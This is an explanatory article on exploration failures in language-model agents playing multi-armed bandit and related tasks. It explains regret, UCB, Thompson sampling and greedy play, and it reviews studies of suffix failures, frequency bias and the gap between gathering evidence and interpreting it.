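# Exploration failures and knowing-doing gaps in language-model sequential decisions

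## Exploration, regret and language models as decision-makers

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts many times and has to learn from the results which actions are worth taking. Examples include a doctor choosing among treatments and a news site choosing a headline for each new visitor. Large language models, which are programs trained to continue text, now do similar work. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) cites uses ranging from designing scientific experiments to playing games. Researchers who test such models repeatedly find two faults. A model may settle early on an option that looks good and leave better ones untried, which is a failure of exploration. It may also state the right action, or the facts that bear on it, and then do something else, which is usually called the knowing-doing gap.

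Exploration failures are easiest to see in a task where good behaviour is already known from theory and can be used for comparison. The standard task is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from it.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so a programmer makes it an agent by writing a loop around it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes one such loop. The prompt first describes a room with five buttons, labelled red, green, blue, yellow and orange, and the goal of collecting as much reward as possible. It then specifies the answer format (the word ACTION, an equals sign and the name of a button) and gives a log of recent steps, with the button pressed and the reward received at each. The model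 writes a little reasoning and ends with an action. A short program finds the action by matching the format, or picks one at random if the text contains no valid action, and passes it to the environment, here the simulated buttons. The environment returns a reward, the program adds the action and reward to the log, and the model receives the new prompt.

The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout a run, so the model can learn about the buttons only from the log. Unless the programmer adds a summary to the prompt, the model has to count how often each button has been pressed and work out its average reward. A run of 100 steps takes 100 separate queries to the model, so experimenters keep their runs short to save money and time.

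A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer or action. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model further, using rewards for its own outputs, and changes its parameters.

### The bandit and its measure of loss

The name comes from a gambler choosing among several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. The simplest version, the Bernoulli bandit, has $K$ arms. Arm $a$ pays 1 with a fixed probability $\mu_a$ and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know these probabilities. At each of $T$ steps, it picks one arm and sees only what that arm pays.

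An agent explores when it picks an arm to learn from the result, and exploits when it picks the arm that looks best now. The two compete for the same steps. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) argues for exploring by asking how an algorithm that always chooses arm 1 would know whether arm 2 is better. But an agent that only tested arms would never use what it had learned.

Regret measures how well an agent handles the conflict. It is the reward lost, summed over steps, compared with always choosing the best arm:

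$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the highest of the payoff probabilities and $a_t$ is the arm picked at step $t$. The formula uses the true probabilities and ignores the actual payoffs, so a lucky win on a bad arm does not reduce regret. If the best arm pays with probability 0.6 and the agent picks one that pays with probability 0.4, regret goes up by 0.2. An agent stuck on that arm has regret of about $0.2T$, which grows linearly. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

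### The greedy rule and how it gets stuck

The obvious rule, called the greedy rule, is to try every arm once and then always pick the arm with the highest average payoff so far. It doesn't account for how little the agent may know about an arm.

Take five arms, of which the best pays with probability 0.6 and the other four with 0.4. Suppose the best arm pays 0 on its single try and at least one other arm pays 1. The best arm's average is now 0. The average of the arm that paid will drift down from 1 as the agent plays it, but it can never reach 0, because the one success stays in the total. So the greedy rule never returns to the best arm. The best arm pays 0 with probability 0.4, and the other four all pay 0 with probability $0.6^4$, which gives

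$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4) = 0.4 \times 0.8704 \approx 0.35$$

About 35% of greedy runs are therefore lost before the first real choice, and this is a lower bound because runs can also fail later. In about 5% of runs, all five arms pay 0 at first, and the next arm to pay keeps the lead for good. If the rule breaks ties at random, that arm is a wrong one eight times in eleven. Even if the best arm pays on its first try, it can later pay 0 several times in a row and fall behind. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose main test is this same five-arm problem, simulated 1,000 greedy runs of 100 steps each. In 48% of them, the rule never picked the best arm in the second half of the run, an outcome they call a suffix failure.

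Starting the greedy rule with more tries of each arm reduces its risk of failure, but slowly. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that after $n$ initial tries per arm, greedy play still fails with a probability that shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Cutting the risk to a tenth therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many tries.

The greedy rule can fail because the agent sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, stress that making choices in sequence does no harm by itself. If the agent saw every arm's payoff at every step, later data would offset bad early luck and the greedy rule would do well. Under bandit feedback, an agent that wrongly rejects an arm stops collecting the only data that could correct the mistake.

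Greedy play does succeed on some bandits. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives an example with two arms whose payoff probabilities add up to a known value. Greedy play succeeds there because each try of one arm is also evidence about the other. It can also do well with very many arms, as *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports, because moving on from disappointing arms already provides some exploration. And when the best arm is far better than the rest, greedy play needs only a little luck to succeed. A good score on such easy bandits is therefore weak evidence that an agent explores.

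### Rules that keep exploring

Epsilon-greedy is the smallest repair to the greedy rule. The agent picks an arm at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows the greedy rule. With five arms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it still tries an abandoned arm about once every 50 steps, so a best arm that started badly can recover. But the random tries fall on poor arms as often as on promising ones, and they never stop if $\varepsilon$ is fixed. In the five-arm problem, this adds 0.016 to expected regret per step even after the agent has identified the best arm. Foster and Rakhlin show that regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ if the designer shrinks $\varepsilon$ to suit the length of the run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) report in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that faster shrinking schedules can reduce this to logarithmic growth, but the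 schedule they cite requires a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next, which the designer would seldom have.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, directs exploration to the arms about which the agent knows least. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed the standard form. The agent plays each arm once, and after that picks the arm with the highest value of

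$$\hat{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it and $t$ is the number of steps. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the agent tries the arm and creeps up while the agent leaves it alone.

Suppose that after 12 steps arm A has 10 tries and an average of 0.6, while arm B has 2 tries and an average of 0.5. The greedy rule picks A. For UCB, $2 \ln 12$ is about 4.97, and the two scores are

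$$\text{A: } 0.6 + \sqrt{4.97/10} \approx 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30$$

$$\text{B: } 0.5 + \sqrt{4.97/2} \approx 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08$$

So UCB picks B. Two tries are too few to judge B, which could easily be the better arm, and its bonus outweighs its slightly lower average. Even if B pays 0 every time from here, UCB tries it three times in a row before B's score drops below A's, to about 1.24, and UCB goes back to A.

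Foster and Rakhlin explain why this keeps regret low. When UCB picks an arm, either the arm is good and the step adds little regret, or the arm's bonus was large. The second case cannot happen often, because each try shrinks the bonus. In the worst case, UCB's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than a logarithmic factor.

However, such guarantees concern long runs. Cesa-Bianchi's lecture slides, *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, give a bound for UCB of $(8K/\Delta)\ln T + 5K$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. For the five-arm problem at 100 steps, the bound is about 950, although an agent that never chose the best arm would lose only 20. The bound falls below the worst possible loss only after about 9,000 steps. Simulation is therefore a better guide than the theorem for the short runs that language models get.

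Thompson sampling is older than either; Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace it to a 1933 paper, the first on the bandit problem. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payoff probability. At each step it draws one value per arm from these distributions and picks the arm with the highest draw. In the Bernoulli bandit, the distributions are easy to update. An agent that starts with a uniform distribution over the values from 0 to 1, and has since seen $S$ successes and $F$ failures on an arm, holds a Beta$(S+1, F+1)$ distribution for it, which narrows around the observed average as results come in.

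With 6 successes and 4 failures on A, and one of each on B, Thompson sampling would pick B with probability 5/13, or about 38%, because that is how often the draw for B is higher. Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would pick it 5% of the time. Thompson sampling adjusts by itself as evidence on an arm accumulates. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which the agent picks three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it spends almost no tries on the arm that is almost certainly not the best.

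UCB and Thompson sampling are simple rules, but a language model making the decisions would have to carry them out in text or in its internal computation. UCB requires exact counts and a square root. Thompson sampling requires randomness, which a model lacks at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable next word.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran UCB (with a smaller bonus, $\sqrt{1/n_a}$) and Thompson sampling on the five-arm problem, again 1,000 times each for 100 steps. Suffix failures occurred in 2% of UCB runs and 1% of Thompson sampling runs, compared with 48% of greedy runs. The rules differed far less in total reward. The median UCB run earned about 51 payoffs in 100 steps and the median greedy run about 48. Over 200 steps, greedy play had a slightly higher median than Thompson sampling, even though 47% of greedy runs still ended in suffix failure. The median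 doesn't show that around half the greedy runs find the best arm and the rest never go back to it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore judged language models largely by which arms they chose.

### Tasks with states and hidden information

In most tasks, unlike in a bandit, an action changes what the agent faces next. The usual model for these tasks is the Markov decision process, which adds to the bandit a set of states and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In tic-tac-toe, which Schmied and colleagues also use, a move earns no immediate reward but may decide the game two turns later. Exploration is harder in these tasks because an untried option may lie at the end of a long series of steps, and random moves seldom produce the right series. Other tasks also hide part of the state. An agent looking for a key in a house sees one room at a time and has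 to remember where it has been. Its best next action may be one that earns no reward but provides a lot of information. One way to measure this is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a question or test will bring. The theory is less settled for tasks with many steps. Foster and Rakhlin consider it essentially complete for problems where each round is a single decision, at least for worst-case questions. For long tasks, they think it unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice and what part it will play in systems that start from a powerful pre-trained model.

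## Greedy choice and repeated actions in bandit tasks

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models explore well in a bandit task without extra training. The models of the time mostly did not, even though they had the whole log of results in their prompts and had presumably seen descriptions of UCB in their training text. Later researchers have reused the study's test problem and measures.

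### Three models and 32 prompts

They tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The main task was the five-arm problem from the previous section, with a gap of 0.2 between the best arm and the rest. They also used an easier four-arm problem, where the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.25.

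Small changes of wording can change what a model does, so failure with one prompt proves little. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five features of the prompt, with two options for each, which gives $2^5 = 32$ designs:

- The arms are buttons in a room, or adverts that a website can show to its visitors.
- The framing is neutral, or it hints at the need to explore.
- The history is a full log of steps, or a summary with the number of tries and the average reward of each arm.
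- The model names one arm, or it gives a probability for each arm and a program draws one.
- The model answers at once, or it writes a chain of thought first.

A summary could help a model that counts badly. Asking for probabilities could help a model that can work out a good mixture of arms but can't draw from it at random. The advert story might prompt the model to use what it has learned about bandit algorithms, because real websites use these algorithms to choose content.

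The experiments also varied the temperature. At temperature 0, any exploration has to come from the model's response to the log. At temperature 1, the software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, which may lead to a different arm.

The number of runs was small, mainly because of cost. GPT-3.5 played 20 runs of 100 steps with each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, about 200,000 queries in total. GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much, so on the main problem it played only ten runs with each of ten combinations. Llama 2, which was nearly free to run but did badly throughout, also played ten runs per combination.

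### Why total reward was too noisy

Total reward is a poor way to judge a bandit player from ten runs of 100 steps, because it depends too much on luck. On the five-arm problem, luck alone gives the total of a single run a standard deviation of about five payoffs. Averaging ten runs reduces this to about 1.5, which is still half the difference between the median UCB run and the median greedy run.

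Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for signs of failure that are visible in a few short runs. One is the suffix failure frequency, the share of runs in which the agent never picks the best arm from some step $t$ to the end. They usually set $t$ at the halfway point, as in the simulations of the previous section. If GPT-4 were as reliable as UCB, the chance of five suffix failures in ten runs would be less than one in a million, so even ten runs can reveal an unreliable agent.

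An agent that picks arms at random would pass this test easily, since it keeps returning to every arm, but it would earn little. The other diagnostic detects this failure by measuring the share of steps so far that went to the least-tried arm, averaged over runs. With five arms, this share can be at most one fifth. For a good algorithm it falls over time, as the agent stops wasting steps on poor arms. If it stays high until the end, the agent has failed to narrow its choice, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a uniform-like failure.

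### How GPT-4 played

The table gives some of the GPT-4 results on the five-arm problem over 100 steps. The "basic" prompt uses buttons, neutral framing, the full log, a single arm as the answer, no chain of thought and temperature 0. The payoffs and tries are converted from the rescaled figures that Krishnamurthy and colleagues report.

| Player | Median payoffs | Suffix failures | Average tries of the least-tried arm | Steps on the best-looking arm |
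|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 49 | 1% | 5.6 | 62% |
| UCB | 51 | 2% | 3.6 | 76% |
| Greedy rule | 48 | 48% | 1.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 53 | 50% | 0.6 | 52% |
| Basic, with chain of thought | 47 | 50% | 1.8 | 78% |
| Basic, with summary | 52 | 60% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Basic, with hint to explore | 49 | 70% | 1.0 | 59% |
| Basic, with probabilities | 47 | 0% | 8.2 | 45% |
| Hint, summary and reinforced chain of thought | 49 | 0% | 6.6 | 69% |

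With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had the highest median reward in the table, above UCB's, although it abandoned the best arm in half of its runs. In those runs it hardly ever chose the best arm, while in the others it found that arm quickly and stayed with it. As with the greedy rule, the median did not reflect the failed runs. GPT-4 tried its least-used arm an average of only 0.6 times in 100 steps, so in several of the ten runs it must have left at least one arm untried.

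A longer test supports this reading. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the basic prompt 20 times for 500 steps each. More than 60% of the runs ended in suffix failure, so the extra steps did not bring the model back to the abandoned arm in those runs. The runs were also long enough to show the effect on reward, which ended well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

Asking GPT-4 for probabilities removed the suffix failures but made it explore too much. It gave even its least-tried arm about eight tries in 100, more than twice as many as UCB did, and its median reward was not far above the average of 44 payoffs expected from random choices. In 20 further runs of 200 steps, the least-tried arm's share of tries stayed roughly level for GPT-4 but fell for UCB and Thompson sampling, and GPT-4 earned clearly less than either.

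The other two models did worse. GPT-3.5 reached suffix failure rates of 85% with several prompts, and Llama 2 ranged from 50% to 100%. On the main button task, only five combinations of prompt and temperature across all three models kept the rate below 15%. In four of these five, the model spread its choices too evenly across the buttons.

### The one combination that worked

The last row of the table shows the remaining combination, in which GPT-4 got the buttons, the hint, the summary and temperature 0, and the prompt asked twice for a chain of thought. The second request was necessary because GPT-4 often skipped its reasoning when only the opening instructions asked for it. With a single request and the same set-up otherwise, three of ten runs were suffix failures.

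Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence of success, because a player that failed a quarter of the time would still achieve this about once in 18 attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore ran the combination again, 40 times for 200 steps each, and found about one suffix failure. It switched arms often and gradually chose the best one more, much as Thompson sampling does.

They then replaced the summary with the full log and changed nothing else. About five of 40 runs failed. They conclude that a summary prepared outside the model is important for good exploration. This matters in practice because nobody may know how to write the summary for a complicated task. But the difference between five failures and one is small. If the two versions were equally reliable, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The median reward was also higher with the full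 log, at roughly 106 payoffs compared with 102 with the summary. The case for the summary therefore depends on failed runs continuing to lose reward in longer play. The 500-step test makes that reasonable to expect, but nobody checked it for this pair.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also report that Park and colleagues had GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o play the same five-arm problem with no suffix failures. Their prompt asked for reasoning and for probabilities, and it adjusted each past reward for how likely the model had been to choose that arm. Without the adjustment, GPT-4 spread its choices more evenly across the arms and GPT-4o had suffix failures. This is a second way to get good play from these models and, like the first, it involves someone processing the history beforehand.

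### Whether the failures come from greed

GPT-4 did not simply follow the greedy rule, although its suffix failure rate with the basic prompt was close to the rule's 48%. With that prompt, it picked the arm with the best average in only 52% of steps (last column of the table). Yet it stayed on one arm for long stretches in the runs that Krishnamurthy and colleagues plotted, so it was often repeating an arm that did not have the best average.

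GPT-4's choices changed sharply when the prompt summarized the log by listing each arm's average. It then picked the arm with the highest average 99% of the time, but six of ten runs still failed. One explanation is that GPT-4 did not reliably calculate the averages from the full log but could read them from the summary. Even with correct averages, an agent can miss the best arm if it ignores how few tries an average is based on.

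On the easy four-arm problem, most GPT-4 set-ups picked the best-looking arm at almost every step and did very well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this to explain why GPT-4 had done well on the bandit task in the SmartPlay benchmark. That task had two arms with a gap of 0.6, which is easy even for the greedy rule.

Another experiment tried to diagnose the failure from single decisions. GPT-3.5 was given a set of 30-step histories and asked only for the next choice, to measure how often it picked the arm that looked best and how often the one tried least. The results depended heavily on how the history had been produced. UCB, for example, picked the least-tried arm 46% of the time after random play but only 9% of the time after its own play. GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt fell within the range of the good algorithms on these single choices, although it failed over whole runs. Choices that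 look sensible one at a time can therefore still miss the best arm over 100 steps.

### How many arms a model tries

Schmied and colleagues used a more direct measure of exploration. Action coverage is the share of the available arms that the agent has tried at least once. If $N_t(a)$ is the number of times it has picked arm $a$ by step $t$, and there are $K$ arms, the coverage is

$$C_t = \frac{\text{number of arms with } N_t(a) > 0}{K}$$

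Their paper appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using the versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). Comparing three sizes from one family makes it easier to see what scale changes.

The task was a text bandit with coloured buttons, run in the loop described in the previous section. Each model played 64 different bandits for 50 steps each. Rewards, previously 0 or 1, were now the arm's mean plus random noise. The means were drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in the main comparison. This noise is larger than the usual difference between two arms, so trying an arm once reveals very little about it.

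With ten arms and a chain of thought, the 2B model tried 40% of the arms on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only about 25%. With twenty arms, the largest models tried 45%. In each case, the models tried most of the new arms in the first ten steps, and coverage then levelled off. To check whether 50 steps were too few, Schmied and colleagues ran the 2B and 27B models for 100 steps on ten arms, and coverage still levelled off.

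The cost of low coverage is easy to estimate. If an agent tries $m$ arms whose means come evenly from between 0 and 1, the best of them has an expected mean of $m/(m+1)$. With all ten arms this is about 0.91. With four arms, as for the 2B model, it is 0.80, so even an agent that always chose perfectly among those four would lose about 0.11 per step. With two or three arms the loss is nearer 0.2. (The models don't stop at random, since they are more likely to settle after a good reward, so the true figures are probably a little better.)

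High coverage does not guarantee low regret, since a player choosing at random would try nearly all ten arms in 50 steps and still have the highest regret. With twenty arms, trying each one once takes 40% of the run. The 9B and 27B models ended with lower regret than UCB in that setting. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run and accept that 50 steps are too few for twenty arms. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence of a fault, because an agent with so few steps may be right to leave some arms untried. The ten-arm result is stronger evidence, because UCB had lower regret than the models there and the models did not use extra steps to explore further.

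The program replaced invalid answers with random presses, often at the first step, when the log was empty. Schmied and colleagues consider the effect negligible because random presses made up at most about 3% of steps. That is true for regret, but less clearly true for coverage. For the 2B model without a chain of thought, 2% of 50 steps is one random press per run, and the model tried only two or three arms altogether. If anything, the smallest models explored less on their own than the coverage figures indicate.

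The names of the arms also had a large effect on coverage. When Schmied and colleagues labelled the arms with numbers instead of colours, leaving the rewards unchanged, the 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% of ten arms and 60% of twenty. A figure such as 65% therefore depends on the prompt as well as on Gemma 2 itself. Changing the order of the instructions and log in the 2B model's prompt had a smaller effect, and coverage still levelled off after a few steps.

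### Copying what the log contains

Schmied and colleagues attribute low coverage to greediness, meaning that once a model has seen a reward, it puts too much probability on the arm that produced it. But low coverage alone can't show this, since a model that just repeated its most frequent action would also try few arms. The two behaviors are hard to tell apart in an ordinary run because a greedy agent keeps choosing the best-looking arm, which then becomes its most frequent choice.

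Their test for frequency bias separates the two with artificial histories. Each history began with 2 to 10 steps of random play on a ten-arm bandit, then repeated the last action up to 100 more times, even if that arm was a poor one. For every history, they computed the probability the model gave each of the ten arms. They did this for five colours with five histories each, which came to about 25,000 evaluations per model.

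They sorted the resulting choices into "frequent", "greedy" and "other". If the most frequent arm also had the best record, they counted choosing it as greedy, so a choice counted as "frequent" only when another arm in the log had a better record.

The 2B model chose the most repeated action 96% of the time overall, and about 70% of the time even with ten repetitions or fewer. Its probabilities became more concentrated as the repetitions increased. The 27B model chose the most repeated action only 14% of the time, mostly preferring the arm with the best record, and it became less certain with more repetitions.

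The 27B model can therefore fairly be described as greedy, but much of what looks like greed in the 2B model's ordinary runs could be copying. The coverage experiment does not show how much. Copying could also partly explain why GPT-4, with the basic prompt, stayed for long stretches on arms that often did not look best, although Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test for it.

### Why a model might copy, and why size helps

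Pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict the next word of existing text. If a log lists blue, blue, blue, the most likely next entry is blue, regardless of the rewards blue has produced. So a model that treats the prompt as text to continue will repeat the most common action. Researchers who train agents to imitate recorded behaviour call a similar fault copycat bias. People usually continue what they are doing, so an agent can match the record quite well by repeating the previous action, and it may never learn the reason for that action.

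The prompt's wording may have increased the copying. It ends with "What do you predict next?", which could as easily mean forecasting the log as choosing a button. Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked more clearly which button the model would choose. Still, the 27B model seldom copied despite receiving the same "predict" question.

In the April 2025 version of their paper, Schmied and colleagues took their results to suggest that frequency bias is an artefact of pre-training. In the 2026 version, they say more cautiously that it may come from pre-training or from the limited ability of small models. This fits the evidence better, because all three Gemma models learned by imitating text but the largest was mostly free of the bias, so imitation can't be the whole cause. Separating the two explanations would require changing the pre-training while keeping model size fixed, which Schmied and colleagues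 did not do.

They also don't explain in detail why the larger model becomes greedy when it stops copying. A plausible explanation is that greedy play demands more of a model than copying, and exploration demands more still. A model can copy just by noticing which colour appears most often, but to be greedy it has to connect each colour with its rewards and compare them. Exploring also requires it to give weight to what the log leaves out, namely the arms with few or no tries and the remaining steps in which new information would be useful. A model that gets better at reading rewards would therefore become greedy before it starts to explore. GPT-4's jump to 99% greedy steps after receiving a summary fits this account, because the summary only made the rewards easier to read.

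Inability to calculate can't fully explain the models' greedy choices. When Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to compute UCB scores, it usually found the right arm but still often picked a greedy one (discussed in a later section). The models chose much better after a program had tried every arm for them. Schmied and colleagues also found that reinforcement fine-tuning raised coverage and reduced copying in the 2B model, but low coverage and copying both persisted.

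Both habits tend to reinforce themselves, because every choice goes into the log that the model reads at the next step. A few early greedy choices make one colour common in the log, and a model with even a slight frequency bias is then even more likely to choose it again. This may partly explain why coverage stops growing so early, though no experiment here has measured the effect.

### Small models, short runs and later tests

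The models in these two sets of experiments are old by 2026 standards. The versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and the Gemma 2 models, which have at most 27 billion parameters, date from 2024. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to larger models, but say this still needs research.

Schmied and colleagues repeated the coverage test, but not the copying test, on Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion. Coverage again flattened within 50 steps. With twenty arms, the best Llama 3 model tried 65% of them and the best Qwen model 35%. Coverage increased less consistently with model size than in Gemma 2. With ten arms, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model covered ten percentage points more than the 14-billion-parameter one. Schmied and colleagues think differences in training data or later tuning may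 explain this.

The small number of runs is a general problem in this field. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) reuses both of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' diagnostics and warns that sweeping claims from 20 trials would be presumptuous. Large effects, such as the model no longer choosing the best arm in half the runs, are credible even with so few trials, but rankings of one prompt against another often aren't.

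Several later experiments on models of similar age had similar results. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compares GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two generations of Google's Gemini on bandits with three and five arms. Models given only a broad objective often settled early on poor arms, while an explicit instruction to explore helped considerably. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had less success with such a hint when they added it to the basic prompt and changed nothing else. They also cite two follow-ups, by Monea and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues, that test contextual bandits, where each step comes with a description such as a user's profile. Both groups found that models failed to explore without substantial help.

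Low regret does not guarantee that a model explores enough. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) applies the suffix-failure measure to 300-step runs by models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, before and after training on bandits. The trained models had lower regret but more suffix failures than the originals. Like GPT-4, they chose the best arm either almost always or very rarely in a given run.

Studies of newer models mostly measure something other than greedy choice and repeated actions. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without extended reasoning, on two-armed and four-armed bandits. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tests models up to GPT-5.2 and finds that frontier reasoning models are better than others at picking the best action from a given history. This task tests exploitation,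 so a model could do very well on it and still never collect the history it needs.

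## How word labels and poor tracking of uncertainty distort the evidence

A model may abandon the best arm because it miscalculates the average rewards from its log, or because it calculates them correctly but doesn't account for how little evidence it has. A program that calculates the averages would help only with the first problem.

The UCB score illustrates four steps that an agent has to get right. The agent must estimate each arm's average payoff, track how uncertain that estimate is (in a simple bandit, this depends mainly on the number of tries), assign a value to that uncertainty, as UCB does with its bonus, and then choose an arm. An error at any step can keep the agent from choosing the best arm for the rest of a run, so a suffix failure doesn't reveal which step went wrong. Several researchers have therefore designed tasks in which only one or two of the steps matter.

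### Finding the best average

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, posted in 2025 and revised in February 2026, Keegan Harris and Aleksandrs Slivkins test exploitation and exploration separately. Their simplest exploitation test gives the model a ready-made log with a reward for each of five arms in every round, and the model has to name the arm with the highest average. Because every arm has the same number of results, the model needs only the first step, estimating averages, and can ignore uncertainty.

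GPT-5 mini made no mistakes on this test. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse as the log grew longer and as the two best averages moved closer together. These errors partly explain why they failed on whole bandit runs with a raw log, although GPT-4 often failed even when it had a summary with the averages.

Averages are harder to work out in a contextual bandit, where an arm's payoff depends on a description that changes each round. Harris and Slivkins used lists of random numbers as descriptions and made each arm's expected reward a linear function of them. They compared the models with linear regression, which is close to optimal here. With two arms and two numbers per description, GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size. GPT-4 with the ability to run Python code did better than GPT-5.2, but the experiment then took over six hours and cost about $70, compared with under five minutes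 and a few dollars without code.

Three methods shortened the log. One kept only the rounds whose descriptions were most similar to the current one. Another grouped similar rounds and reported each arm's average reward in each group, and the third did the same but kept only the groups nearest the current round. On a log of 4,000 rounds, too long for any of the models to read whole, GPT-4 chose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time with these summaries. Asking it for a chain of thought lowered this to between 60% and 85%. With five arms and five numbers, GPT-4o reached about 60% with the best summary, which was better than with the full log but well below linear regression.

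Each round of the last exploitation task described a room in words, with, for example, a bear, a cake, a key and a coloured button, and the model chose an action such as petting the animal or pressing the button. Some rewards followed common sense (petting a bear earned almost no reward), while others followed arbitrary rules about the button's colour and the time of day. Linear regression can't represent such rules exactly and chose correctly only 70% of the time, yet every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse, and GPT-4o with Python did worst. So newer models have largely stopped misreading simple logs but still misread complicated ones. These tests don't show whether a model handles uncertainty well, because the logs always included the reward of every action.

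### Choosing what to observe

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates collecting evidence from interpreting it. Its game has four buttons that each light up red or green. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Only the final answer counts, so the player never has to give up reward to get information. In each round the program blocks up to three buttons, which forces players to change their choice.

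The rule for weighing the evidence is exact. All four buttons start out equally likely to be the biased one. Each red result multiplies a button's weight by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and each green result multiplies it by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. Suppose button A has shown red on its only press, while B has shown five reds and one green. A has the better record, but the weights are

$$\text{A: } 1.8 \qquad \text{B: } 1.8^5 \times 0.2 \approx 3.8$$

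If each of the two untried buttons has a weight of 1, the probability of being the biased button is about 50% for B and about 24% for A. A player who compared only the shares of red would pick A. The final answer depends on the number of results as well as their average, so it tests the first two steps together.

The best way to collect evidence in this game is to press the available button that is most likely to be biased. A green result nearly rules that button out, while another press of a button that has already shown several greens would seldom change the answer. A player who presses and answers optimally wins 67.8% of games on average.

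Guiomar and colleagues had 46 people play 100 games each and ran at least 1,400 games for every model and setting. People won about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. The study also calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won using the evidence from each player's presses. The difference between 67.8% and the perfect reasoner's win rate is the loss from sampling, meaning the choice of what to press. The difference between the perfect reasoner's win rate and the player's own is the loss from inference. The table gives both losses in percentage points. It includes eight reasoning models with adjustable reasoning effort; their low-effort figures are calculated from the average improvements the study reports.

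| Player | Loss from sampling | Loss from inference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning models, low effort | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| Reasoning models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

More reasoning thus mostly improved how the models interpreted evidence. Every model lost more through sampling than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one setting. In some games the models made invalid presses, for example on blocked buttons, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those games. After this exclusion, though, the evidence that reasoning helps inference more than sampling is fairly thin, with only eight models and $p = 0.043$ on a one-sided test.

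The gap seems to arise in the last two steps, where a model has to use what it has worked out to decide what to observe. Greedy choices aren't the fault, since the best rule in this game is to keep testing the leading candidate. Lack of effort doesn't explain the gap either. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, at high effort, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) when sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 when giving its answer. Inability to work out the probabilities is also an unlikely cause, because the games had many different lengths, and a model that answers well after five rounds should be able to make the same calculation in the middle of a longer game.

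Models that reasoned less made much larger errors in using the evidence. From 2-round to 15-round games, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points for reasoning models at high effort, about 11 for models with a short chain of thought and 3 for models that answered at once. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a statistical description of each player's memory. The best players gave old and new results nearly equal weight, while many weak ones either forgot early results or gave them too much weight. In one game that they plot, the evidence switched from favoring button C to favoring button A around round 11. The internal activity of gpt-oss-20b made the same switch a few rounds later at high effort but stayed close to its usual pattern for C at low effort. This is only one game, and it doesn't prove that the activity controlled the model's choice.

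### Names as a substitute for trying

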